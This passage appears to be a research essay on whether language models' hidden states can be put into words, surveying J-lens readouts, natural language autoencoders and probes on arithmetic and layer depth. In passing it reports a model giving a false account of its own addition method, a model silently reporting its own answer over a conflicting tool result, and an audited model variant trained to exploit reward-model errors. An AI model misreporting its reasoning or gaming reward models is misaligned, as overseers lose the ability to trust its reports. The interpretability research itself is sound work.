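Kharlapenko and colleagues, for example, found a feature that was active on words beginning with "Char". When they asked Gemma for its meaning, some answers referred to a gift, as in "charity", and others to something charming. The feature concerned spelling, and the model had described words that shared those letters, but someone who read only the answers might conclude that the state mixed generosity and charm. Asking the model to repeat "X" four times worked somewhat better, so the original question was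 part of the problem. Meng and colleagues' trained verbalizer labeled a similar feature, which was active on "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume", as "gu- prefix". The label describes the feature well, although no single word names it.

We can distinguish the two cases by subtracting a suspected part. If a state combines France and Germany, subtracting the France direction should leave a state that a verbalizer describes as Germany. If we subtract a direction for charity from the "Char" feature, the remainder should still respond to "chart" and "Charlie".

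This test requires knowing what counts as one feature, and that depends on the dictionary. Gurnee's group warn that a sparse autoencoder may combine representations that should be separate. A dictionary entry that seems to have no name could therefore be a mixture of two features that each have a name.

Such entries are common, and tests of trained verbalizers mostly leave them out. Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B, and for 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. They therefore trained and tested their verbalizer only on features with a consistent pattern and a label that fit it. This was sensible for training, but their agreement scores cover only features that people could already describe in English. Li and colleagues' scoring method doesn't need a reference label, so researchers could use it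 to test a verbalizer on the excluded features.

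## Calculations caught part-way

Arithmetic doesn't raise the question of what counts as a single feature, because anyone can work out the correct intermediate results. To calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a model would normally reach 21 and 42 before 49. All three values have names, but the stages between them may not. A model that has found the last digit of a sum but not the rest is in a state that people rarely talk about, and its procedure may not resemble any method taught in school. A verbalizer could therefore report the values correctly and still fail to describe the calculation.

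### 21, then 42, then 49

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee's group gave this calculation to Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 49 without writing any working. They tracked the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 in the J-lens readout at the last token of the prompt. None of the three values appeared in roughly the first third of the model's depth. They then rose together until about layer 71, on a scale where 100 is the full depth, and separated there in the order of the calculation. 21 reached the top first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. When the researchers replaced states at different depths, the depths that affected the calculation matched those in the readout.

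A model can also calculate while it writes about something else. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while it copied a sentence about a painting. Midway through the word "crookedly", the readout was "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes this part of the model as a working memory for intermediate variables. It also reports a replication of the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

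The readouts list values without the operations that connect them. A change from 21 to 42 could come from doubling or from adding 21. The model may not need to store the operation, since "* 2" is still in the prompt and attention can retrieve it. A state saved between the two values might therefore contain 21 but no representation of the upcoming doubling.

### Numbers as positions on circles

Gurnee's group had little success swapping number words. Across the categories they tried, a swap was more likely to work if the original state pointed strongly along the concept's J-lens vector, and this alignment was weakest for number words. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of them doesn't line up with the J-lens vectors.

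Work on how models add gives some reason to take the misalignment seriously. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three open models on sums of two numbers below 100. They found that the state for a number $a$ is approximately

$$h(a) \approx C\,B(a), \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right]_{T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100}$$

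where $C$ is a fitted matrix and there is one cosine and one sine for each period $T$. Each pair places the number on a circle that it travels around once every $T$ steps. The entry $a$ grows steadily, which stretches the circles into a helix.

This representation turns addition into rotation, because the angles for $a$ and $b$ add up to the angle for $a+b$:

$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\tfrac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\tfrac{2\pi b}{T}$$

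To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, start with 36 at six tenths of the way around and 59 at nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at five tenths, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention brings the two numbers' helices to the last token, MLP layers combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into scores for the answer.

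If Claude represents numbers in a similar way, swapping two J-lens vectors could leave most of a number's circles unchanged, and layers that use the circles would continue with the old number. This can't be the whole explanation, because swapping the J-lens vectors that represent line lengths did change the count the model reported. Perhaps a number lines up with its token only once the model has prepared it for a report, and not while the model is still calculating with it.

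*Beyond the Readout* (2026) describes a more direct case of a number stored away from the directions that produce words. The experiment starts from a prompt such as 17 + 14 and a state $h_b$ near the end of the calculation. It then borrows from two other sums, whose answers $y$ and $\tilde y$ share a first digit but not a second, such as 52 and 57. One projection, $\Pi_D$, picks out the readout directions, and another, $\Pi_L$, picks out a separate set of directions organised by numerical identity:

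$$h_b \rightarrow h_b + \Pi_D(h_y - h_b) + \Pi_L(h_{\tilde y} - h_b)$$

The readout part of the new state comes from 52 and the other part from 57. The model's second digit matched the part from 57. So while the model was writing the 5, it already held the rest of the answer in a form that did not affect that token. The number 57 has a name, but a reader that used only the readout directions would miss the 7.

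### The method a model uses and the one it describes

A procedure is harder to decode than a value because it may not be in any one state. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum at about 92. A parallel path handles the last digits. It includes a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

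Haiku's explanation is a false account of what it did, but that doesn't show that the model's states can't be described. Nobody gave Haiku a hidden state to describe. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, whereas its ability to add came separately, from being trained to predict correct answers. "Near 92 and ending in 5" is a complete English description of the partial result. We can also describe the procedure in English, as the last paragraph did, but only because the researchers compared features across many layers and prompts.

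A verbalizer that receives only one state can't be expected to describe the whole calculation. The state can hold the results of the two paths, but the rule that combines them is in the weights, and the state may contain no record of it. If a verbalizer leaves out the parallel paths, it may have failed to read the state, or the state may have contained nothing about them. If it mentions carrying, it may be repeating the explanation that the original model would give.

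An intervention could test whether a verbalizer reads a partial result or guesses it. Researchers could advance the sum by one step on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so that it ends in 6, without changing its approximate size or the prompt. A verbalizer that reads the partial result should then report a number ending in 6, while one that recovers "36 + 59" and does the addition itself would still report 95 or a final 5.

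Descriptions can sometimes identify where a result came from. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach recounts a case from the research on natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in which Claude Opus 4.6 was given a problem whose answer was 491. A code tool returned 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. According to the NLA's description at that token, the model had worked out the answer in advance and was attending to its own result instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this. Knowing the source of the number is useful to an auditor, but the description did not explain how the model had reached 491.

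### Competition problems without any working

Hu and Greenblatt (2026) ran the most thorough test of whether verbalizers can follow a calculation, in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* They used about 900 competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests and the rest from Hungarian high-school ones. Greenblatt had assembled the set for *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, an earlier Redwood Research study of how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. That ability matters for safety because nobody can monitor reasoning that never appears in the text.

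Hu and Greenblatt tested the public NLAs for three open models, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model ten solved examples, followed by the problem repeated five times, and required an immediate answer. The NLA described the model's hidden state at the last token before the answer, taken from a layer about two-thirds of the way up. Five runs of Claude Opus 4.7 then judged whether the description revealed the answer, the method, the intermediate values and any mistake.

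Gemma answered only 15% of the problems correctly and Llama 18%, so many of their answers may have been guesses. Hu and Greenblatt therefore focused on the 123 easiest problems, those that Claude Opus 4.5 estimated a typical entrant in a selective American contest could solve within a minute. Gemma and Llama each got 45 of these right.

| What the description revealed, on the 123 easiest problems | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
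|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singled that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hinted at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Resembled a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The NLA for Qwen2.5 did much worse than those for Gemma and Llama. When Gemma and Llama answered correctly, the descriptions usually included a relevant number or method, but often among several others, with nothing to show which was right.

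The difference between right and wrong answers suggests that the verbalizer may be solving the problem again instead of reading the model's answer. If it were reading an answer that the model had settled on, it should be able to read wrong answers too. If it recovers the problem and solves it again, it will mostly find answers that the original model could also find, since it began as a copy of that model. This would also explain why descriptions preceding Gemma's wrong answers gave some sign of the correct answer in 24% of cases. But when a model gets a problem wrong, it may not have settled on an answer at that layer, and then an accurate description couldn't identify one.

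The graders knew which answers were wrong, which might have made them stricter. To check, Hu and Greenblatt had them regrade the descriptions for wrong answers, with the correct answer shown as the model's output. The graders moved five problems up a grade on whether the description indicated the correct answer. This suggests some bias, but much less than would be needed to explain the results in the table.

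### Right values inside the wrong problem

The best example is a question about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). Gemma correctly answered 2. The description gave the formula $m = (y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$ and listed several possible values, including "14/7" and "2". The fraction is what we get by putting the two points into the formula:

$$\frac{9-(-5)}{6-(-1)} = \frac{14}{7} = 2$$

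The same fraction came up when Hu and Greenblatt changed the solved examples and removed the repetitions, so it was probably not a coincidence. Knowing that the question concerns slope is enough to guess the formula, but not to guess 14/7. The verbalizer must have obtained either the fraction or enough information about the points to calculate it. The descriptions never mention the points, and one gives the slope of a "quadratic curve", but the verbalizer may recover more of a problem than it writes down.

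The descriptions were stranger for a question about how many 24-cent cans of soup one can buy for a dollar. The description for Llama was about copper prices and dividing 166 by 4, but it also contained the calculation's most informative number, 4.166666666666667, which is what a calculator shows for 100 ÷ 24. The one for Gemma was about dividing a dollar by 25 cents and mentioned candies. Both included the correct answer, 4, but a reader who didn't know the question couldn't have reconstructed the calculation from either.

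Hu and Greenblatt also tried an activation oracle for Qwen3 8B, asking it to show each step of the model's computation. For the soup problem, it wrote a solution that divided 100 cents by 25 to get 4. It was clearer than the NLAs and did somewhat better overall, though it sometimes misled the graders with fluent text it had made up. When the researchers gave it the states from the text of the problem, it wrote convincing solutions about as often for problems the model got badly wrong as for the rest. When it wrote a convincing solution to a problem the model got badly wrong, it had evidently recovered the problem from those states, solved it itself, and attributed the solution to the model. Even without those states, it sometimes made up and solved a different problem that happened to have the right answer.

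### Correcting a mistake by editing its description

A description of a mistake should be harder to make up than a description of a correct solution. In one promising case, Gemma was asked for the smallest positive $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite. The answer is 6, since 65 and 63 are both composite. Gemma answered 561, the smallest Carmichael number, which is a composite number that passes a standard test for primes. The description mentioned "Carmichael properties" and the smallest composite number that is a pseudoprime, which seemed to explain an otherwise baffling answer.

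Hu and Greenblatt replaced these references with references to powers of two that have composite neighbours. They then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a vector and added it to Gemma's state, much as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had done to change a rabbit to a mouse. This changed Gemma's answer to 6.

The controls undermine this result. Among 65 problems that seemed suitable for such edits, a problem's own vector corrected the answer in 11 cases, and a vector from another problem chosen at random did so in 10. For many of these problems, almost any disturbance might have led Gemma to the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.7 could also guess the Carmichael mistake from the question and the wrong answer, without the description. When the researchers had Gemma invent descriptions from the same information, three in ten mentioned Carmichael.

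The description lists 6 among the possible answers but doesn't contain 561. So the verbalizer didn't simply work backwards from a wrong answer it had written down. The state may have held some information about the correct answer, which would help explain why a push in an unrelated direction was sometimes enough.

Only two of Gemma's 763 wrong answers across the whole set had descriptions that identified a mistake with reasonable confidence, and neither was on an easy problem.

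### Reconstructions that lose to a constant guess

A verbalizer can't be expected to explain a calculation if its descriptions don't distinguish one problem from another. Hu and Greenblatt tested this by comparing the NLA's reconstruction $\hat h$ of each state with a single constant vector, the average direction $\bar h$ of the states in the set:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat h - h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar h - h\rVert^2}$$

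This score is the fraction of variance unexplained, or one minus the fraction explained (FVE). A score above 1 means the NLA is less accurate than the constant. For Qwen2.5, the score was above 1 across the competition problems. The researchers then varied only the price of a can in the soup problem. On these variants, all three NLAs were less accurate than the constant.

An NLA can fail this test even if it scores well on ordinary text. If it leaves 30% of the usual variance unexplained, and the variants of one problem differ by only 10% of the usual variance, its FVU on the variants would be 0.3/0.1, or 3. The descriptions can still contain information about the price when the FVU is above 1, since a reconstruction can follow small differences and still have a large error from other causes. Gemma's NLA did detect changes in the price, while Qwen2.5's barely did. But given the scores, one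 can't argue that the descriptions must contain the details because the reconstruction would otherwise be worse.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions for each model from the problem statement alone. A single invented description usually led to a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten worked as well as the real one. The real descriptions may therefore contain nothing about the model's reasoning beyond what a well-informed guess would include.

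### Weak readers and calculations that never happened

Kantamneni, who worked on both the helix and the NLAs, acknowledged in an online reply to a commenter that NLAs handle numbers poorly. He wrote that numbers are the kind of detail NLAs confabulate, and that they might need to be run on more tokens. He also questioned whether the commenter was looking for the right intermediate value. He thought the calculation was (8 − 5) × 2, which gives no reason to expect the 13 that the commenter had in mind. If the model didn't need 13, its absence from the NLA's output doesn't count against the NLA.

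Hu and Greenblatt suggest that better reconstruction might help, but results in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) make this less certain. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and had the model answer almost 5,000 problems from the MATH benchmark without showing its working. A judge checked whether the description of the model's state just before the answer mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. Scores rose quickly over the first 100 training steps and then declined, although reconstruction kept improving.

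Bazzani and Mossing think that information about techniques may help reconstruction too little, so longer training replaces it with information that helps more. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more extreme gap between the two goals. An NLA that started from implausible statements reconstructed states almost as well as a normal one, though 99.3% of its statements remained implausible. Giving the verbalizer information from earlier tokens brought no clear gain on the MATH test either. This differs slightly from Kantamneni's proposal, since one can also run an ordinary NLA separately at each token. But Hu and Greenblatt found that the answers changed little when the last token couldn't use most of the processing between the problem and itself, so the last token is probably the right place to look for most of the calculation.

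In some cases, Gemma may not have done the calculation yet. Hu and Greenblatt trained linear probes to predict the first token of Gemma's answer. The probes were right about 80% of the time at the last layer, but at the layer the NLA reads, they did no better than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. The probes had little training data, so they may have missed answers that were there. The descriptions from that same layer singled out 42% of Gemma's correct answers on the easy problems, so either the state held those answers in a form the probes couldn't read or the verbalizer finished the calculations itself.

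Very little of this points to states that can't be put into words. The numbers that the verbalizers got wrong all have names, and the J-lens, a much simpler reader, found such numbers in Opus 4.5. Weak readers and unfinished calculations account for most of the failures, but the results for Gemma and Llama don't show how much each contributes. The grading did not cover the partial results that might lack names, such as a number's last digit without its approximate size. Hu and Greenblatt want their test repeated with NLAs for the most capable models, which can solve harder problems without writing anything down and so should have more unwritten reasoning to describe.

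## States that can be described only at certain layers

In the tests on competition problems, linear probes could usually predict the first token of Gemma's answer from the last layer, but not from the layer that the verbalizer reads. A researcher who describes states from only one layer could conclude that a model can't describe something, when a description would have worked a few layers earlier or later.

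A description can fail at one layer and succeed at another for several reasons. The content may be absent from the state, because the model hasn't computed it yet or holds it at a different token. It may be present in a format that the reader can't interpret. Or a later layer may have overwritten it. If the content is absent or overwritten, there is nothing at that layer to describe. Only a format problem could mean that the state holds something the model can't put into words, and even then the reader may be the cause.

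### How an entity comes together over the early layers

The earliest evidence comes from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had Vicuna 13B describe the state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" after each of its first layers.

| Layer | Vicuna's description | Apparent subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | A title for reigning queens and queens consort | Some princess |
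| 5 | A title for the wife of the Prince of Wales | Any Princess of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates and marriage | Diana |

At first, the state at the last token, "Wales", holds little beyond that word. Attention then adds information from earlier words, starting with the nearest. At layer 3, the model has already processed Diana's name, but that information is still at an earlier token, so a description of the state at "Wales" that leaves her out is correct.

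For "Alexander the Great", the descriptions went from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander. "The Great Depression" may have been a reasonable guess about an unfinished state, one that held only the word "Great" and a hint that it belonged to a name. We would call the same description a confabulation if we compared it with the text.

To test whether this pattern was general, Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in a set of trivia questions and compared the model's descriptions with Wikipedia's. The overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and it was much lower for the less popular entities.

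The rise and the fall in scores need separate explanations because the experiment changed two things at once. Each state went into the describing run at the same layer it came from, so moving up a layer gave the original run one more layer to build the entity and the describing run one fewer to interpret it. The scores rose even though the describing run had fewer layers left, so the improvement must have come from the states. The fall could have come from the method, and the researchers suggest placeholder contamination as the cause.

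### Words that become readable as wholes

A similar process happens inside single words. A tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", none of which means what the word means. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the layer at which the state of the last piece comes to represent the whole word.

They first took words that have their own token and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer of Llama 2 7B, they checked whether the state of the last piece was closer to the original word's input embedding than to any other. This worked well from layer 8, peaked at over 80% of words around layer 15 of 32, and then declined. When they introduced typos instead, the rate at which the state matched the correctly spelled word peaked at about 40%.

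A word that always takes several tokens has no embedding to compare the hidden state with, so researchers used self-decoding. They gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", replacing X at the input with the hidden state. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the word in 64% of cases. The rate fell as states were taken from later layers.

This decline occurred either because the later states held the word in a format too unlike an input embedding, or because the model had begun to replace the word with its prediction of the next one. Kaplan and colleagues suggest the second explanation for the artificially split words. The placeholder X can't explain the decline, because the state replaced it before the first layer of the describing run.

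For 23% of the multi-token words, the model couldn't reproduce the word from its hidden state at any layer. Kaplan and colleagues take this as a hint that the model's internal vocabulary doesn't include those words. But the test required the exact word, so a state that held the right meaning but not the spelling would have failed.

The assembly starts earlier than these readouts suggest. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, compared pairs of split words that share a piece. Llama 2 7B successfully assembles "poor" from "po" and "or", but does badly with "error" from "err" and "or". At the last piece, they replaced the attention output in the "error" run with that from the "poor" run, one layer at a time. Doing this in the second layer moved the eventual state 53% of the way towards the result of the successful "poor" run. Doing it in any later layer had little effect.

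So the crucial information reaches the last piece by the second layer, well before the model can repeat most words from the state. The signal is also faint, since the vectors that the three most important attention heads write have an average cosine similarity of only 0.05 with the whole word's embedding. The MLP in the same layer then combines this signal with the piece that is already there. For a few layers, the word is therefore only partly formed, and comparing the state with whole words would miss it.

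Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models, but the number of layers varied. Models that encode position by rotating vectors inside attention needed one to five layers, while those that add a learned position vector to each token's embedding needed five to ten. A layer number from one model is therefore a poor guide to another, even for a task as basic as reading a word.

For some words, the model never combines the tokens into a representation of the whole word. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" or "iet" next, as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". A verbalizer that failed to find "advanced" in the last token's state would probably be right. They studied only words that also exist as single tokens, so we can't infer from their result how many of Kaplan and colleagues' 23% failed in this way.

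### Where the J-lens finds content

Representations of single words and names form in early layers, but more abstract content seems to appear in later ones. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee's group divided Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three bands by depth, on a scale where 100 is the full depth.

| Depth | What the J-lens readout contains |
|---|---|
| Roughly the first third | Noise, mostly impossible to interpret |
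| About 38 to 92 | Abstract content that persists from token to token |
| The last few layers | The next token |

For instance, when Sonnet concentrated on citrus fruits while copying the sentence about a painting, "orange" ranked first in the readout at a range of middle layers partway through the word "crookedly". In the final layers, the top readout was "edly", the rest of the word.

Several measurements put the boundaries in about the same places. One measured how often the top token in the readout stayed the same at nearby positions in the text, which was close to chance in the early layers, rose sharply at the start of the middle band, and fell again at the end. The readout's ability to predict the model's next token rose slowly through the middle band and jumped in the last few layers. The researchers note that the change is more gradual in some models, and that measuring only 25 layers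 makes it look sharper than it is.

As the researchers acknowledge, all these statistics depend on the J-lens, so they can't show whether the lens fails to resolve content in the early layers or those layers contain nothing verbalizable that is both linearly accessible and able to affect the output. Their experiment with blended countries gives some independent support for a boundary at the start of the middle band, since the states converged on one country at about that depth.

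The J-lens could plausibly miss a direction that matters, because it averages a state's effect on the output over many contexts. Suppose that moving an early state in some direction makes the word "bank" more likely in half of those contexts and equally less likely in the other half, because later layers combine the state with other information. The average effect is zero, so the lens misses the direction even though it matters in every context. This cancellation has more chances to occur for early states because more layers follow them.

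The older experiments show that early states contain information that a model can describe. Vicuna 13B described Diana from a state 15% of the way through its 40 layers, and Llama 2 7B could repeat whole words from states at about 16% to 22% of its depth. If Claude is similar, self-decoding can already identify a person at depths where the J-lens readout is noise.

But the two methods test different things. In self-decoding, the state passes through many more layers in the describing run before the model writes a word. If Vicuna has a counterpart to Claude's middle band, the state from layer 6 passed through that band before the model described it. The experiment therefore shows that the early state contained enough information to identify Diana. It doesn't show that the information was already in a form the model could report, which the J-lens is meant to measure.

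### One hidden motive at two depths

The choice of layer also mattered in the audit of the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that exploited errors in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on states from just before the model's midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a feature for reward-model bias. They read the state at the token that opens the assistant's turn for nine prompts, including a question about hidden goals and a request for an omelette recipe. The descriptions mentioned reward-model bias more often as training went on, and some named the fictional Oxford study from which the model had learned about the errors.

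NLAs trained at two-thirds of the model's depth never mentioned reward-model bias. They often mentioned the model's individual habits, though, so they weren't simply bad at describing hidden states.

This difference is some evidence that the earlier descriptions came from the state. A verbalizer for this model begins as a copy of it, so it has its own knowledge of the Oxford study. If that knowledge alone had produced the descriptions, it would probably have produced them at the later layer too.

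What happened to the idea between the two layers is less clear. The model might use the general motive to select a particular habit, after which only the habit matters. In that case, "add chocolate" would have replaced "reward models like chocolate" by two-thirds of the way through the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues also found no features for reward-model bias in the later layers, which fits this explanation.

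A missing feature is weak evidence, though, because the sparse autoencoder in the same audit had no feature for the general idea even at the layer where the NLA described it. The NLAs at later layers were also trained separately, and may have learned to leave out an idea that contributed little to reconstruction. A probe for the general motive at both depths would help decide between these explanations.

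### The octagon's formula and its answer

A single verbalizer can also read several layers. In the tests on competition problems, Gemma 3 27B correctly answered that a convex octagon has 20 diagonals. The general formula is

$$\frac{n(n-3)}{2}, \qquad \text{so for } n = 8: \quad \frac{8 \times 5}{2} = 20$$

At layer 37, the description mentioned a formula for the number of diagonals in an octagon without giving it, and put a 5 in brackets. The formula appeared in the description of layer 38 and stayed in most of those that followed. The answer appeared at layer 39 and also stayed. For a shape with n corners, the formula is n(n − 3)/2, because diagonals connect each corner to every corner except itself and its two neighbours, and dividing by two avoids counting each diagonal twice.

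This looks like a calculation in progress, like the arithmetic in which 21 and 42 rose to the top of the J-lens readout before 49. But Gemma may have remembered the answer and recalled the formula alongside it. The order is slight evidence against this, since a memorised answer could have appeared well before the formula. Gemma could also evaluate the formula for $n = 8$ without showing any working, so it could have calculated the answer this way. The 5 might be the value of $n-3$ or a stray number of the kind these descriptions often contain.

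The verbalizer learned to read states from layer 41, and it works only somewhat on the few layers around that one. The formula could have been in the state at layer 30 in a format the verbalizer never learned. Layer 38 is then the first layer at which the formula was both present and readable, but Gemma may have retrieved it earlier.

Small differences between neighbouring layers can also be noise. In the problem about a line's slope, the formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer each appeared in the descriptions of several nearby layers, but not all of them. Gemma probably did not lose and recover the fraction repeatedly. A one-layer gap in a single problem is therefore weak evidence for the order of two steps, although the octagon's formula and answer were unusually stable once they appeared.

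In another problem, a later layer may have overwritten a result. The description of an earlier layer pointed to the correct answer, 11, but Gemma wrote 19, and some descriptions of later layers contained 19. If Gemma did reach 11 and then replace it, a researcher who looked only at the later layers would have missed the correct result.

### Changing how the state goes in

To find out why a description fails, researchers can vary the layer the state comes from, the layer it goes into, and its length when it goes in. They can also train a map to convert it first. The causes should respond differently:

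| What researchers vary | Content absent | Unreadable format | Content overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source layer | Descriptions begin to work at a later layer | The layers that work depend on the reader | Descriptions work at earlier layers and then stop |
| Target layer | No improvement | May improve | No improvement |
| Insertion strength | No improvement | May improve | No improvement |
| Learned affine map | No improvement | May improve | Improves only if a trace survives |

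The reason for the "no improvement" entries is that no conversion can add information about the content. If $c$ is the content, $h$ the state and $f$ any fixed conversion, then

$$I(c;\, f(h)) \leq I(c;\, h)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity tells us about another. If the state tells us nothing about $c$, neither does any rescaled or remapped version of it. The describing model can still infer things from whatever else the state holds, as it does with the largest city in the United States, so the table applies only if researchers rule out such inferences.

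Layers can overwrite content in the residual stream only by adding to it. A layer can erase content by adding a vector that cancels it, or layers can add so much other material that the content becomes a tiny part of the state. Scaling up the whole state doesn't help recover faint content, because it strengthens everything equally, but a map that amplifies the right direction might.

The NLAs show how much insertion strength alone can matter. The state is inserted as a token's embedding, so it must pass through all the early layers before it reaches any that normally handle such vectors. The researchers found that the state had to be much longer than a typical embedding. They suggest, though they haven't studied this closely, that a long vector passes through the early layers relatively unchanged.

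The geometry makes this plausible. Each layer normalises its input before using it, so it adds roughly the same amount to a long vector as to a short one. If the early layers add a total of $u$ at right angles to an inserted vector of length $\alpha$, they turn it by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\alpha}$$

If $u$ has length 10, a vector of length 2 turns by 79 degrees and ends up nearly perpendicular to its original direction, while a vector of length 100 turns by only 6 degrees. The state and its content are the same in both cases, but only the longer vector is likely to reach the middle layers in a recognisable form.

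To choose $\alpha$, the researchers fine-tuned the verbalizer at various strengths, once with the correct descriptions and once with shuffled ones. The wider the gap between the two final losses, the more the verbalizer must have been learning from the inserted vectors. From these trials they derived a rule of thumb, which is to make the inserted vector about as long as the 75th percentile of states at its source layer $\ell$:

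$$\alpha \approx \mathrm{Quantile}_{0.75}\big(\lVert h_\ell \rVert\big)$$

They report that the verbalizer is quite sensitive to $\alpha$ and that they didn't adjust it again during reinforcement learning. An NLA could therefore fail because $\alpha$ was poorly chosen. They also tried an affine map, $f(h) = Ah + b$, which can rotate and stretch the state as well as lengthen it. It improved performance slightly in informal tests, and they tentatively recommend it.

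The layer a state is inserted into can also affect the result. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted affine maps from the layers of a smaller model to those of a larger one in the same family, and used the larger model to predict the smaller one's next token. The predictions were best when the state was inserted at a matching depth, but inserting it into the larger model's early layers also worked well. When success depends on the target layer, failure at one target layer is weak evidence about the state.

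A learned map can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose researchers fit a map from layer 30 states to layer 41 states to find out whether the octagon's formula was present at layer 30. The map might learn that geometry problems tend to produce formulas and supply a likely one before Gemma has retrieved it, much as the tuned lens skips ahead to the answer. Testing the map on kinds of problem not used to fit it would reduce this risk.

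### When a probe succeeds and a description fails

Ghandeharioun and colleagues found cases of this kind when they compared patching with linear probes at extracting facts such as a country's currency. Patching did better in the early layers and at least as well in the middle ones. Nearly all the cases where the probes did better came from later layers. The researchers think that by then the states have shifted towards predicting the next token, which makes the fact harder for the model's own computation to retrieve.

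If a probe succeeds on new examples, the state contains information about the fact, or about something that reliably goes with it, so the information is not completely absent or erased. The description then most likely failed because of a format problem, and a different target layer or a learned map would be worth trying.

Kaplan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the last tokens of real words from those of nonsense words made from the same pieces. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers and reached 89% at layer 13. By that layer, the model was already getting worse at repeating multi-token words from their states. The classifier's success doesn't show that a state holds everything the model would need to describe or repeat a word, because a state can indicate that "unhappiness" is a word without indicating which word it is.

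Busigin and Pinter's probe has an even narrower target. It uses an early layer to predict whether the model will assemble a split word by the end. Given one success and one failure, it ranks them correctly 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% in natural text. It might do so by detecting that two pieces fit together, before the state holds anything that could be called a word.

A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In Merin's experiment, the model did not use the leftover country information to reach its answer, so a description that omitted it could still have fully explained the answer, even though it would have left out part of what the state contained.
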